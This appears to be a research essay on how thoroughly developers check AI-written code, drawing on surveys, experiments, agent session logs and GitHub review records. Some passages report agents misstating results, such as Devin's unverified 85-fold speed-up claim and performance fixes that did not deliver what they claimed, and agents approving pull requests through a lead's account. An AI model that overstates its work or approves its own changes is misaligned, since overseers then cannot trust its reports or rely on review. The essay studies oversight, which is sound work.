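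| LeadDev, reported by Kerner | The same group | Understanding AI changes as thoroughly as human ones | 26% very confident |
| Wu and colleagues | 203 users of coding agents | Carefully reviewing code their agents wrote | 52% say most or all of it |
| Rahman and colleagues | 239 practitioners | Evidence needed for AI pull requests, compared with human ones | 61.1% need more |
| O'Brien and colleagues, open question | 506 scientists who program | How they judged the AI's output in one task | 52.8% ran the code, 2.8% used a test suite, 2.0% asked a colleague |
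| O'Brien and colleagues, closed questions | The same group | Regular practices in their programming generally | 28.7% unit tests, 33.6% code review |

Closed questions about general habits tend to produce the higher figures. Respondents see checks listed that they might not have thought of, and each decides what a typical week looks like. Asking people to agree or disagree with statements has a further weakness, because some people agree with almost anything. Rahman and colleagues avoided that format for this reason. Sonar used it, so its 48% may be somewhat too high even as a measure of what developers believe about themselves.

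Open questions about one occasion are harder to answer with a stock phrase, and they produce lower figures. They miss checks that people forget or take for granted, and the occasion that comes to mind may not be typical. They are probably the better of the two kinds of question for finding out what people do, but the number of people who mention a given check is at best a lower limit on the number who use it.

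Questions about standards and intentions, like those on blocking a doubtful pull request, show what reviewers think they should do. The answers are useful because a reviewer who sees no need for extra care with AI code is unlikely to take any. But a respondent can sincerely hold a standard and meet it only when work is quiet. The 61.1% who need more evidence and the 50% of agent users who sometimes approve code they don't fully understand come from different samples, but many developers could truthfully give both answers.

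All the percentages in the table are shares of people, not of changes. A developer could probably say how many of her last ten AI-written changes she read in full and how many she ran. Her memory would be imperfect, but her answers would give shares of changes that researchers could compare with a log of the same ten.

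## Experiments and tool logs that record checking as it happens

Researchers have observed checking in experiments, where they follow a few dozen people closely, and in tool logs, which cover thousands of ordinary sessions in less detail. In one experiment, a researcher watched professionals work, and they looked through most of the code their agent produced. In logs from everyday use, people approve nearly every action an agent asks to take, yet they complain about or correct its work after almost half of their prompts. None of these studies measured the share of AI-written changes that somebody read before committing them.

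### Programmers who labelled their own recordings

One influential method dates from 2022, when AI coding mostly meant autocomplete. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied 21 people using GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code in grey text whenever a programmer paused. Copilot's telemetry recorded when each suggestion appeared and whether the programmer accepted it, but not what the programmer did between those events, so the researchers also recorded the screen. Each participant spent up to about 20 minutes on a small task, such as plotting data, and then immediately watched the recording in short segments, each running from one logged event to the next. They gave each segment one of 12 labels, including "Writing New Code", "Debugging/Testing Code" and "Thinking/Verifying Suggestion". The average participant labelled about 149 segments.

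Verifying suggestions took 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity. Writing new functionality came second with about 14%. The 22.4% is a share of time, so it doesn't show how many accepted suggestions were properly checked. It also leaves out running the code, which had its own label, and any segment in which someone read a suggestion and then started typing, so the true share of time spent checking may be higher. But the labels are partly self-reports, and participants may have favored "verifying" because it sounds better than other options such as "Not Thinking". They were, however, describing a few seconds of video rather than a typical week.

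Participants could also choose the label "Deferring Thought For Later" when they accepted a suggestion without fully verifying it but planned to do so afterwards. Postponing the check made sense because accepted code appears in colour, which makes it easier to read, and because Copilot often offered a function one line at a time, so the first lines made little sense alone. Participants used the label 61 times. In 53.2% of cases they checked the suggestion immediately after accepting it. The researchers don't report what happened in the rest. Participants edited 53% of the suggestions they had postponed checking, compared with 18% of those they had verified first.

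When developers accept suggestions first and check them later, the checking is easy to miss in a log of acceptances. For these suggestions, the average verification time was 3.25 seconds counting only the time before acceptance, and 15.21 seconds including checking afterwards. Acceptance times alone would have missed almost four-fifths of the checking time.

All the participants came from one large organisation, and 11 of the 21 had never used Copilot before. Some of their attention to its suggestions may have been curiosity.

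### Watching developers supervise an agent

*Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) adapted the labels for coding agents. The researchers observed 19 Microsoft employees using the agent in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. The participants worked on 33 open issues, mostly bugs and feature requests, in open-source projects they had contributed to before. This time the researchers assigned the labels.

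Participants followed the agent's steps live for 84% of their prompts. They reviewed the diff after 67% of the responses that changed code. They also debugged or tested the code themselves in 21 of the 33 issues.

Participants rejected changes only 10% of the time, but 52% of their requests for code changes asked the agent to refine something it had already written. They usually kept imperfect code and had it repaired, so the low rejection rate doesn't show that they were careless. They may also have read some of the other third of responses, since they had often watched the edits appear and could still review the same lines in a later diff. The 67% is a share of responses, so the share of finished changes that someone reviewed could be higher or lower.

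The conditions probably encouraged care. Participants worked on a researcher's computer during a video call, thought aloud and knew that the researcher was studying how they used the agent. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this may have changed how participants behaved. The agent also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now several generations old, and failed often enough to make careful checking worthwhile. Participants were satisfied with the result on 16 of the 29 issues that remained after excluding four they had dropped for outside reasons. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, also recorded developers' screens in a 2025 trial of whether AI made them faster.

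Eye tracking can show whether a developer is looking at an open diff, which a screen recording can't. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as each reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as AI-generated. Participants looked at the same code for longer when it had the label. The difference was about 15 seconds, or 60%, on one 25-line passage, and negligible on very short ones.

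The researchers also measured how far participants' eyes jumped between points, because people tend to make shorter jumps when they read closely. The label made no difference to the length of the jumps. Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but Khojah and colleagues concluded that participants had spent more time on it without being more thorough. That seems a little harsh, since looking at a passage for 60% longer is a form of extra care. The researchers had planted faults in the files but didn't count how many each person found, which would have been a better test.

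### How students accepted an agent's edits

In a July 2026 experiment described in *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues recorded how people accepted an agent's edits and then tested whether they understood the result. They asked 54 computer science students to build a browser game, a variant of tic-tac-toe. They randomly gave students either an agent that edited their files directly or a chatbot that offered only generic snippets of up to five lines, so that students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

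Students had 50 minutes and didn't know a test would follow. Afterwards they answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions. The agent group had finished more accurate games in less time, but scored much lower on the questions.

The agent presented its edits as diffs, and the 27 students who used it could respond in four ways:

| Response to the agent's edits | Students who used it | Share of responses | Average comprehension score | Average score on a skills quiz beforehand |
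|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting again, which accepted the edits automatically | 6 | 5% | 61.5% | 60.3% |
| Editing by hand or clicking "Reject" | 15 | 32% | 66.1% | 68.2% |
| Clicking "Accept All" | 20 | 49% | 66.4% | 66.9% |
| Clicking "Accept" for each file | 7 | 14% | 77.7% | 71.4% |

The numbers of students add up to more than 27 because some used several methods, and their scores count in each row.

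Students who accepted edits file by file scored 16 points higher than those who accepted them by sending a new prompt, a difference of about two questions out of 12. They had also scored 11 points higher on the skills quiz, but the order of the four methods stayed the same when Balepur and colleagues adjusted for this. Still, each method had only six or seven students, and the researchers describe this part of the analysis as exploratory. Students also chose their own method, so going through the files may have helped them understand the code, or those who already understood it may have been more willing to go through the files. Even the file-by-file group scored below the chatbot group on average.

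Students who edited the code by hand or rejected changes scored no better than those who clicked "Accept All". This is surprising, because someone who rewrites a line has presumably read it. So a person's response to a diff may be a poor measure of how closely they studied it.

Students with low comprehension may still have checked the game. They could see it running beside their code, and the researchers report that some therefore felt no desire to review the changes. Playing the game is a reasonable way to find out whether a full row wins, but in a log of clicks, these students would appear to have accepted everything without checking.

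### What a session log records

Suppose the developer at the online shop lets a logging tool record the session in which her agent changes the discount function. The log will contain her request, the agent's commands and edits, her answers when it asks for permission, any interruptions and her later messages. If she writes "it still accepts yesterday's code", an analyst can tell that she tried the changed function. If the page works and she commits the change, the log doesn't show whether she tested three codes or none.

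Logs therefore capture checks that find a problem much better than checks that find none, because a developer who finds nothing wrong has nothing to tell the agent. This also makes trends hard to interpret. If agents make fewer mistakes, developers who check as much as before will still complain less.

The largest published figures come from two sources. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers sessions from late 2025 and early 2026 in Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a public collection of sessions from open-source developers who had installed Entire, a tool that saves agent sessions alongside the commits they lead to. The collection first came out in April 2026, and by September it held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. In both sources, a turn is one request from the user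 and the work the agent does in response.

| Logged event | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| User lets the agent act without any manual approval | About 20% of sessions for users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions | Anthropic |
| User interrupts the agent | 5% of turns for users with around 10 sessions, about 9% for experienced users | Anthropic |
| User interrupts the agent | 4.5% of turns | Baumann and colleagues |
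| User corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports a failure | About 46% of prompts | Baumann and colleagues |
| Agent-written code reaches a commit | 59.4% of the code agents produced | Baumann and colleagues |

When Anthropic collected its data, Claude Code asked for approval by default before running commands or modifying files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A developer who turned these requests off might still read the finished diff, perhaps more patiently than if the agent had interrupted her repeatedly.

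Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the agent and intervene when something goes wrong. The reasons for interruptions, which Claude itself categorized, partly support this. The most common, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections, which is hard to do without following the work. But 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, which takes less attention to notice. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway.

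The figures may not show the same people changing their habits, either. They cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

### Approvals that people rarely refuse

Anthropic released more approval data in August, while arguing that an automated check should replace most permission requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

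Most of the commands were probably harmless, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people weren't paying attention. Anthropic also reports a more direct test, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and the text of one permission request in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

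The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own files might do better. The drop over a session is harder to explain this way, and it fits the idea that people stop reading requests they have approved dozens of times. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 63% of agent users said they required approval or warnings before risky actions. They may well do so, but this offers little protection if they approve requests without reading them.

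People examine plans more closely. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the step where an agent finishes planning and is about to start work made up 0.1% of the agent's actions but was the last step in 14.7% of interrupted turns. Some of those interruptions may be rejected plans. Plans may get more attention because they are short and easy to change. But the agent hasn't yet written the code at that point, so approving a plan doesn't replace checking the result.

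These approval figures are becoming dated. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have used the automated check by default, so later logs will contain fewer human decisions about individual actions.

### Corrections, deletions and unrecorded reading

Users pushed back in 46% of prompts, which is the strongest sign in these logs that people notice problems. The figure is approximate because Baumann and colleagues used a language model to classify the messages. Users pushed back about as often in sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code. Such sessions made up 41% of the collection, and their share rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months.

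Developers may have noticed the problem without reading any code, because the program crashed or a button was in the wrong place. The figure also covers the whole conversation, including early drafts, so a developer who corrected the agent several times might still have committed the final version without looking at it.

Discarded code is also ambiguous evidence of checking. Before committing, users deleted roughly 30% of what agents wrote, so they made a decision about it, but a person can throw away a whole approach without reading it line by line. In sessions where the agent wrote almost everything, 65.0% of its code reached a commit, compared with 55.9% where people and agents wrote the code together. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher rate could reflect better code or less scrutiny.

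The overall survival figure also changed, from 44.3% in the April release to 59.4% in September. By then the collection had more than tripled in size and included a larger share of sessions from agents other than Claude Code. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), for example, still uses the older figure. That paper also summarises Tang and colleagues' analysis of 11,579 Cursor and GitHub Copilot sessions, which found that developers passed some of the work of understanding and validating code to the agent. Kumar and colleagues saw this too, with 16% of prompts asking the agent to run tests. A log can show that a developer asked for the tests, but not whether she looked at what they covered.

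The developers in SWE-chat are also unusual. They agreed to publish their sessions, and knowing that strangers can read the log may make them more careful, as a researcher watching on a video call might. About 16% of sessions come from Entire's own repository. The collection also lacks some of the firmest rejections, because a session in which the developer abandoned all of an agent's work led to no commit and so was never included.

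Time is the most obvious evidence of reading, but it is difficult to use. When Baumann and colleagues calculated session length, they left out any period of more than two minutes in which neither the user nor the agent did anything. This sensibly excludes breaks, but it also excludes the ten minutes a developer might spend studying a long diff without typing. Mozannar and colleagues could tell reading from absence because their participants watched the recordings afterwards and labelled the gaps.

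## Repository records of AI-written pull requests

Code repositories hold records of millions of pull requests, far more than any experiment or collection of session logs covers. The records begin only when someone submits a change. For each pull request, GitHub stores the account that opened it, the changed lines, the comments and review verdicts with their authors and times, and the account that merged it. Researchers use these records to calculate a no-review rate, the share of merged pull requests with no recorded human review, though they differ on what counts as a review.

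One large study found that between mid-2025 and early 2026, people became much more likely to take part in reviewing agent-written pull requests. Another found that most such pull requests get no human review. Their findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies count different things.

### How researchers identify an agent's work

GitHub doesn't record whether a person or a language model wrote a line of code, so researchers look for traces that agents leave. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) recognised three agents by the names of their branches, the separate copies of a project in which they prepare changes. These names begin with "codex/", "copilot/" or "cursor/". The researchers recognised Devin by its GitHub account and Claude Code by the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude" in the pull request's description.

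A developer can easily remove signs of AI use by renaming a branch or deleting the co-author line, and code copied from a chat window leaves no such signs. Studies usually treat all code without these signs as human-written, so their human groups contain some AI-written code.

Many of these studies use AIDev, a public dataset of agent-written pull requests. Its November 2025 release lists 932,791 pull requests but has comments, reviews and other details for only 33,596 of them (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026, *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*). OpenAI's Codex wrote 65% of that smaller group and Claude Code only 1.4%, so results from it mostly show how people handled Codex's pull requests in 2025. A later version of AIDev contains 2.7 million pull requests.

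### Unreviewed merges became rarer

The study that found rising participation is *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used 3,100 articles and Reddit discussions to build a theory of how agents affect code review, and they also analysed what happened to real pull requests. They chose repositories with at least ten stars (bookmarks from GitHub users, a rough measure of popularity) that had received both agent-written and human-written pull requests between May and November 2025. They sampled 3,000 of these repositories, could retrieve 2,860, and collected more than 2.5 million pull requests running up to February 2026.

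In mid-2025, over 50% of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 the figure had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the rate for human-written ones, which stayed at about 14% throughout. The share of repositories that merged all their agent-written pull requests unreviewed fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13%.

That second figure could have fallen without any change in review habits. A repository that skips half its reviews at random has a one-in-two chance of merging everything unreviewed in a month with one agent-written pull request, but only a one-in-eight chance in a month with three. The first figure pools all pull requests, so busy projects strongly influence it. In the typical repository the no-review rate was near zero in every month, so a minority of projects did most of the unreviewed merging and may account for most of the fall.

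The overall no-review rate also depends on which agents wrote the pull requests. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 364 merged agent-written pull requests by hand. They found feedback or corrections from reviewers in 29 of the 49 from Copilot, but in only 1 of the 167 from Codex. If Codex's share of pull requests shrank after mid-2025, the overall no-review rate would probably have fallen even without more careful reviewing.

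In projects that merge some pull requests without review, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agent-written tests were merged unreviewed, compared with 41% of refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does, and 25% of bug fixes. The rates for human-written changes ranged only from 8% to 14%. The researchers suggest that projects choose which agent-written changes to review according to risk. That is sensible up to a point, since a new test can't break the product itself, though it can repeat the code's mistakes and so hide them.

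The biggest complication is that Agarwal and colleagues count a pull request as reviewed even if its author is the only person in the discussion. They also broke down who took part, averaging across projects over the whole period:

| People in the review discussion | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
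| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The top row is higher than the February figures because its average counts small projects as much as large ones and includes the early months.

If the developer who ran the agent is considered the author, only another person's review counts, and 74.6% of agent-written pull requests went without one, compared with 52.0% of human-written ones. If the agent is considered the author, the developer's review counts too, and the agent's figure drops to 34.5%, well below the human one. Agarwal and colleagues regard both readings as defensible. The first suits the question of whether a colleague looked at the AI's work, and the second suits the question of whether any human did.

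More people can take part without looking more closely. Agarwal and colleagues cite research by Yu and colleagues, which found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. The later *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analyzed leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found fewer human review comments per line as the amount of code grew. Comments per line can fall just because AI writes longer code. All three findings could be true if more pull requests get some human attention while each line gets less.

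### Why another study found so little review

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) analysed the 33,596 detailed records of agent-written pull requests in AIDev. They found no recorded review for 61.4%, reviews only by AI tools for another 22.7%, and visible human participation in the remaining 15.9%. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents' attempts to make software faster, cites this research as evidence that most agent-written pull requests receive no human review.

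| | Agarwal and colleagues | Duma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Mid-2025 to February 2026 | 2025 |
| Repositories | At least 10 stars, with both agent-written and human-written pull requests | At least 100 stars |
| Pull requests counted | Merged | Merged, rejected and still open |
| Human review | Any person in the discussion, even the author alone | Comments by people; an approval without comments doesn't count |
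| Agent-written, without human review | Over 50%, falling to about 12% | 84% |
| Human-written, without human review | About 14% | 69%, in repositories with both kinds |

The dates explain part of the difference, since AIDev's records come from a period when Agarwal and colleagues also found a high rate of unreviewed pull requests. The choice of repositories also explains some of it. When Duma and colleagues looked only at repositories with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, the share of agent-written pull requests without visible human participation fell from 84% to 70%.

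But the largest cause is probably what each study counts. The clearest evidence is in the human-written pull requests, where Agarwal and colleagues found a steady rate of about 14% and Duma and colleagues found 69%. Changing attitudes to agents can't explain that difference, so it must come mainly from which repositories, pull requests and traces the researchers included.

The two studies agree much better on how agent-written and human-written pull requests compare. In repositories with both kinds, Duma and colleagues found human participation in 30.1% of agent-written pull requests and 30.8% of human-written ones. Most agent-written pull requests in AIDev had no recorded human review, but the same was true of human-written ones in the same repositories, and it would be misleading to report the first fact without the second.

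About 26% of human comments on agent-written pull requests gave instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. People may give such instructions after reading the code carefully or after only glancing at a failed test. The remaining comments aren't all careful reviews either, since Duma and colleagues put "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me) in the same category as detailed criticism.

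### Why agent-written pull requests merge faster

Agent-written pull requests merged faster than human-written ones in every month that Agarwal and colleagues studied. In May 2025 the median time from opening to merging was roughly 20 minutes for agent-written pull requests and 5 hours for human-written ones. By early 2026 it had risen to 2 to 3 hours for agent-written pull requests and about 8 hours for human-written ones. Agents' pull requests may merge faster because reviewers look at them less closely, or because agents get smaller and easier jobs.

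Some evidence suggests that agent-written pull requests get lighter review. Half of them received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human-written ones. Agent-written ones were also less likely to attract heavy discussion relative to their length, so small changes alone don't explain the lack of comments.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues made a more closely matched comparison, using 2,275 agent-written and 2,275 human-written merged pull requests from popular Python projects, with equal numbers from each project in each period. The agent-written ones still merged faster, but only slightly. In a random pair with one of each, the agent-written one would have merged faster about 57% of the time. This small gap suggests that part of the large speed difference in less closely matched comparisons comes from agents working more often in projects that merge everything quickly. The median number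 of comments was one for both groups, but the average was higher for agent-written pull requests, at 2.24 against 1.54.

The evidence on the size of agent-written pull requests is mixed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research that found them to be smaller and more localised, while Agarwal and colleagues note that other studies disagree. In the matched comparison, the number of changed lines hardly differed overall between agent and human pull requests. Copilot's changes were smaller than human ones and merged faster, which fits the second explanation. Codex's changes also merged faster, with fewer comments, but were barely smaller. Claude Code's changes were larger and took about as long to merge as human ones.

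But Codex may have had easier tasks. Agents most often worked on documentation, updates to outside software packages and tests, and the researchers didn't match the two groups by task. They also traced later bug fixes to the changes that had introduced the bugs, and found that agent-written pull requests were no more likely to be the source. If fast merges had let through many extra bugs, those pull requests would probably have been the source more often. However, the method relies on words such as "fix" in commit messages and can't find bugs that nobody has noticed.

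Merge speed also depends on who merges the code. Yoshioka and colleagues found that, among merged pull requests, submitters merged 77.5% of the agent-written ones themselves, compared with 57.6% of the human-written ones. A developer who merges her own pull request doesn't have to wait for a colleague, and she may have read the code before opening it. Merge time is therefore a poor measure of how closely anyone read the code, because it includes time spent waiting and leaves out any reading done before the pull request was opened.

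Figures for merged code also leave out many of the pull requests that reviewers criticised most. In Yoshioka and colleagues' data, each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.8% lower odds of merging for agent-written pull requests, but 2.7% higher odds for human-written ones. When people review AI-written code, they may do more work than on human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. That fits the stricter standards many reviewers reported in surveys, though the analysis doesn't cover code that nobody reviewed.

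Easier tasks and self-merging probably explain much of the fast merging. Lighter review may well explain some of the rest, particularly for Codex, but merge times can't show how much.

### What company data add

Public repositories may not resemble companies' private ones. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covers two years of data from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. Faros sells the platform that collects this data, so it benefits when managers decide they need such measurements.

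Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use, and reported that 31.3% more pull requests were merged without any review in the high-use quarters. The report doesn't give a starting level. If the figure refers to the share of pull requests, a team might have gone from 10% unreviewed to 13%, or from 40% to 53%. If it refers to their number, part of the rise comes from a 16.2% increase in merges per developer. Faros also counts AI reviews as reviews, so merges without human review may have risen by more than 31.3%.

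Agents opened fewer than 1% of these pull requests, so the result is mostly about developers who use AI and submit the code themselves. Studies of public repositories often count these developers' pull requests as human. In the same comparison, the median time in review rose more than fivefold. Time in review can include waiting as well as reading, and teams may be skipping some reviews because the queue is so long. Much else changed in these companies during the two years in which AI use grew. Faros also published only metrics with a statistically significant relationship to AI use, so readers don't see the ones that stayed flat.

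LinearB, another company that sells such measurements, reports that AI-assisted pull requests merge at less than half the rate of human-written ones (Lines, in *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code*). Reviewers rejecting bad code may explain only part of this gap. Peralta and colleagues inspected 353 rejected agent-written pull requests and found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% ended for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and the rest had no visible reason for rejection.

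### Checks without records, and records without checks

A missing review doesn't prove that nobody checked the code, because the submitter may have done so before opening the pull request. If the developer at the online shop maintains its software alone, the record looks the same whether or not she checked the code before merging it. If she adds a commit to the shared code without a pull request, none of these studies will count it.

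A second person may check the code without leaving a comment. Peralta and colleagues found reviewer involvement in 56 merged pull requests, and in half of them the reviewer had added commits to the agent's work. A count of comments could miss these reviews, although fixing code is stronger evidence of having read it than most comments are.

An approval doesn't prove that the reviewer read the code. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a fintech startup, points out that approval counts don't measure understanding. Qi and colleagues describe a pull request in which Devin claimed to have made a scheduling function 85 times faster. One maintainer suggested a stricter limit for the speed test, another approved the change, and the first maintainer then merged it 1.1 hours after it was opened. By the standards of most repository studies, this change was well reviewed, but nobody reported measuring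 the speed-up again.

Qi and colleagues then ran 30 other merged performance fixes themselves. Eighteen delivered the improvement they claimed, three fell short, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Repeating the measurement before merging would have shown that the main claim didn't hold for the other 12. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the software behaved on inputs that the tests didn't cover. The sample is small and included only fixes that changed a test.

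## Studies that both ask and measure the same developers

Most of the evidence so far comes from separate groups of people. The developers who told Sonar they always check AI-written code are not the ones in Anthropic's logs, so any difference between the survey answers and the logged behavior could come from who took part. The strongest design available is to ask developers about their checking and record the same developers at work, which avoids this problem.

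Comparing what developers say with what they do works best one developer at a time, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Suppose one developer says she reads 90% of her AI-written changes and another says 30%, but recordings show that each reads 60%. Their claims also average 60%, so a researcher who compared only the averages would find no gap.

### Reading every line in 9% of the time

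METR designed its 2025 trial to find out whether AI made developers faster, but the trial also produced some of the best evidence on checking. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, mostly bug fixes and new features, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers usually recorded their screens, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

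In a survey afterwards, the developers reported how they had read the AI-generated code they included in their work. They could answer that they had only checked its output without reading it, that they typically skimmed it, or that they typically read every line. Twelve of the 16 chose every line. This question is better than most in the company surveys because it covers a specific activity and a definite period. It also covers only code the developers kept, so someone who glanced at a bad suggestion and discarded it could still truthfully answer that they typically read every line.

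The researchers had people label 143 hours of the recordings in pieces as short as ten seconds. After discarding faulty recordings, they kept 84 hours of video from 74 tasks. Developers could use AI in 44 of those tasks, where they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. Cursor usage data, available for 13 developers, showed that they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's generations.

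Although 9% looks low, it may be enough time for developers to read every line. The usable recordings averaged about 68 minutes, so 9% is roughly six minutes per task. In the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues, participants looked at code labelled as AI-generated for about 40 seconds when the passage had 25 lines, and for about 20 seconds when it had six. At those rough reading speeds, a developer could read about 110 to 225 lines in six minutes.

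But developers spent some of the six minutes cleaning up code, and some reading code they then rejected. If cleaning took half the time, and developers kept 44% of what they read, they had about 80 seconds per task to read the code they kept, which is enough for roughly 25 to 50 lines.

The claim is plausible for a task that ended up with 30 AI-written lines, but hard to believe for one with 300. Becker and colleagues couldn't count exactly how many lines were written by AI and how many by people, so it's unclear whether the claim is true.

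The people labelling the videos may also have counted some reading of AI code under other labels. They counted looking at diffs in Git, the program that records a project's history, as Git work, so a developer who accepted a change and read it just before committing may have added nothing to the 9%. They also had separate labels for running tests and for trying out a solution by hand. About one in six of the 44 recordings showed no AI use. If the average includes them, the share was nearer 11% in tasks where developers did use AI.

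The 9% is thus compatible with reading every line if the tasks contained fairly little AI code, but it doesn't confirm that anyone did. Because it is an average across tasks, it also doesn't show whether the 12 developers who claimed to read everything spent longer reading than the other four. Their claim gets some support from another survey answer, in which over half of the developers said they usually made major changes to AI code, which is hard to do without reading a good deal of it.

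### Wrong about speed, right about hours

The trial became famous for a different mismatch, between the developers' estimates of how AI affected their speed and the measured effect. Before starting, they predicted that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterward they estimated that it had cut that time by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Domenic Denicola, who took part in the trial, gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 40% for the slowdown.

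Developers who misjudged AI's effect on their speed did not necessarily exaggerate how much of its code they read. The effect on speed is unusually hard for developers to judge for themselves. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so each developer had to guess how long it would have taken the other way. Developers can remember whether they usually read AI code or skim it, although they may have more reason to flatter themselves about it.

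The developers misjudged how AI affected their working time, but they reported the time itself accurately. They wrote down how long they worked on each task, and the main result rests on those notes. When Becker and colleagues used the length of the screen recordings instead, the slowdown was 25%, compared with 24% from the notes on the same tasks. A question about reading habits is probably harder to answer accurately than one about how long a task took, but easier than one about how AI changed that time.

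Participants had agreed not to use AI on some tasks, but the recordings show that someone used it in three of 54 such recorded tasks, at least once apparently by accident. METR also dropped a developer from the study for widespread cheating.

METR measured the 19% slowdown with tools from early 2025, and its later estimates suggest a speedup. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time to finish tasks with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

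METR considers even these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup could be much higher. Developers held back some tasks from the study because they expected AI to speed up those tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), many also work on several tasks at once with agents, which makes the time per task hard to measure.

Developers' own estimates have grown much larger. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The returning developers' 18% time saving is equivalent to working about 1.2 times as fast. The two figures come from different people and periods, so the gap doesn't show how wrong anyone's estimate was, but METR has tentative reasons to doubt answers that large. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, perhaps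 because they remembered the earlier trial.

### Reviewers who did more than they reported

Khojah and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners and also interviewed them. The practitioners looked longer at code with an AI label but didn't scan it more closely. In the interviews, 20 said the label hadn't changed their approach or their criteria. The other 12 said they had looked for different things in the labelled code, such as logical errors or poor style.

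If the 20 behaved like the group as a whole, they paid more attention to AI-labelled code than they reported. According to the researchers, even people who described no change tended to give the labelled parts a brief extra look. One test manager said that AI code deserved more trust than human code and got little attention unless there was time to spare, but spent longer on the two labelled files than on the two unlabelled ones.

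The participants who said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly were wrong in the opposite direction, if the length of eye jumps is a good measure of care. Gaze patterns didn't clearly differ between participants who said they had changed their criteria and those who said they hadn't. Both mismatches are small, and they partly cancel out.

The label included the request that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it, some by going back and forth between the two. Reviewers of unlabelled code had no such text. Some of the extra time may therefore have come from comparing the code with the request, which is a sensible check but not evidence of distrust.

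### A perfect record and two candid engineers

*Who Approved This?* compares what reviewers said with a company's approval records. It covers twelve weeks at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software and was preparing for a security audit. The author is the startup's technical lead, who directed many coding agents at once and managed its two other engineers.

From 3 October 2026, the company required every change to its product's main branch to have approval from an account other than the author's. Over the next two weeks, the team merged 263 pull requests into that branch, excluding automatic dependency updates, and all had a valid approval. For 71 of them, an agent had submitted the only valid approval through the lead's account. The lead kept no record of which of these decisions he made himself and which he left to agents. The other 192 had an approval from an engineer's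 account, so only these relate to what the two engineers said about their reading.

On 18 October the lead privately asked each of the two engineers to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that they had read and understood every changed line of agent-built pull requests. One chose 3 and explained, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line." The other chose 4.

Judging by the records, the engineers here appear to have checked everything, but they claim to have checked less. This is the reverse of the usual account, in which developers claim more checking than is recorded.

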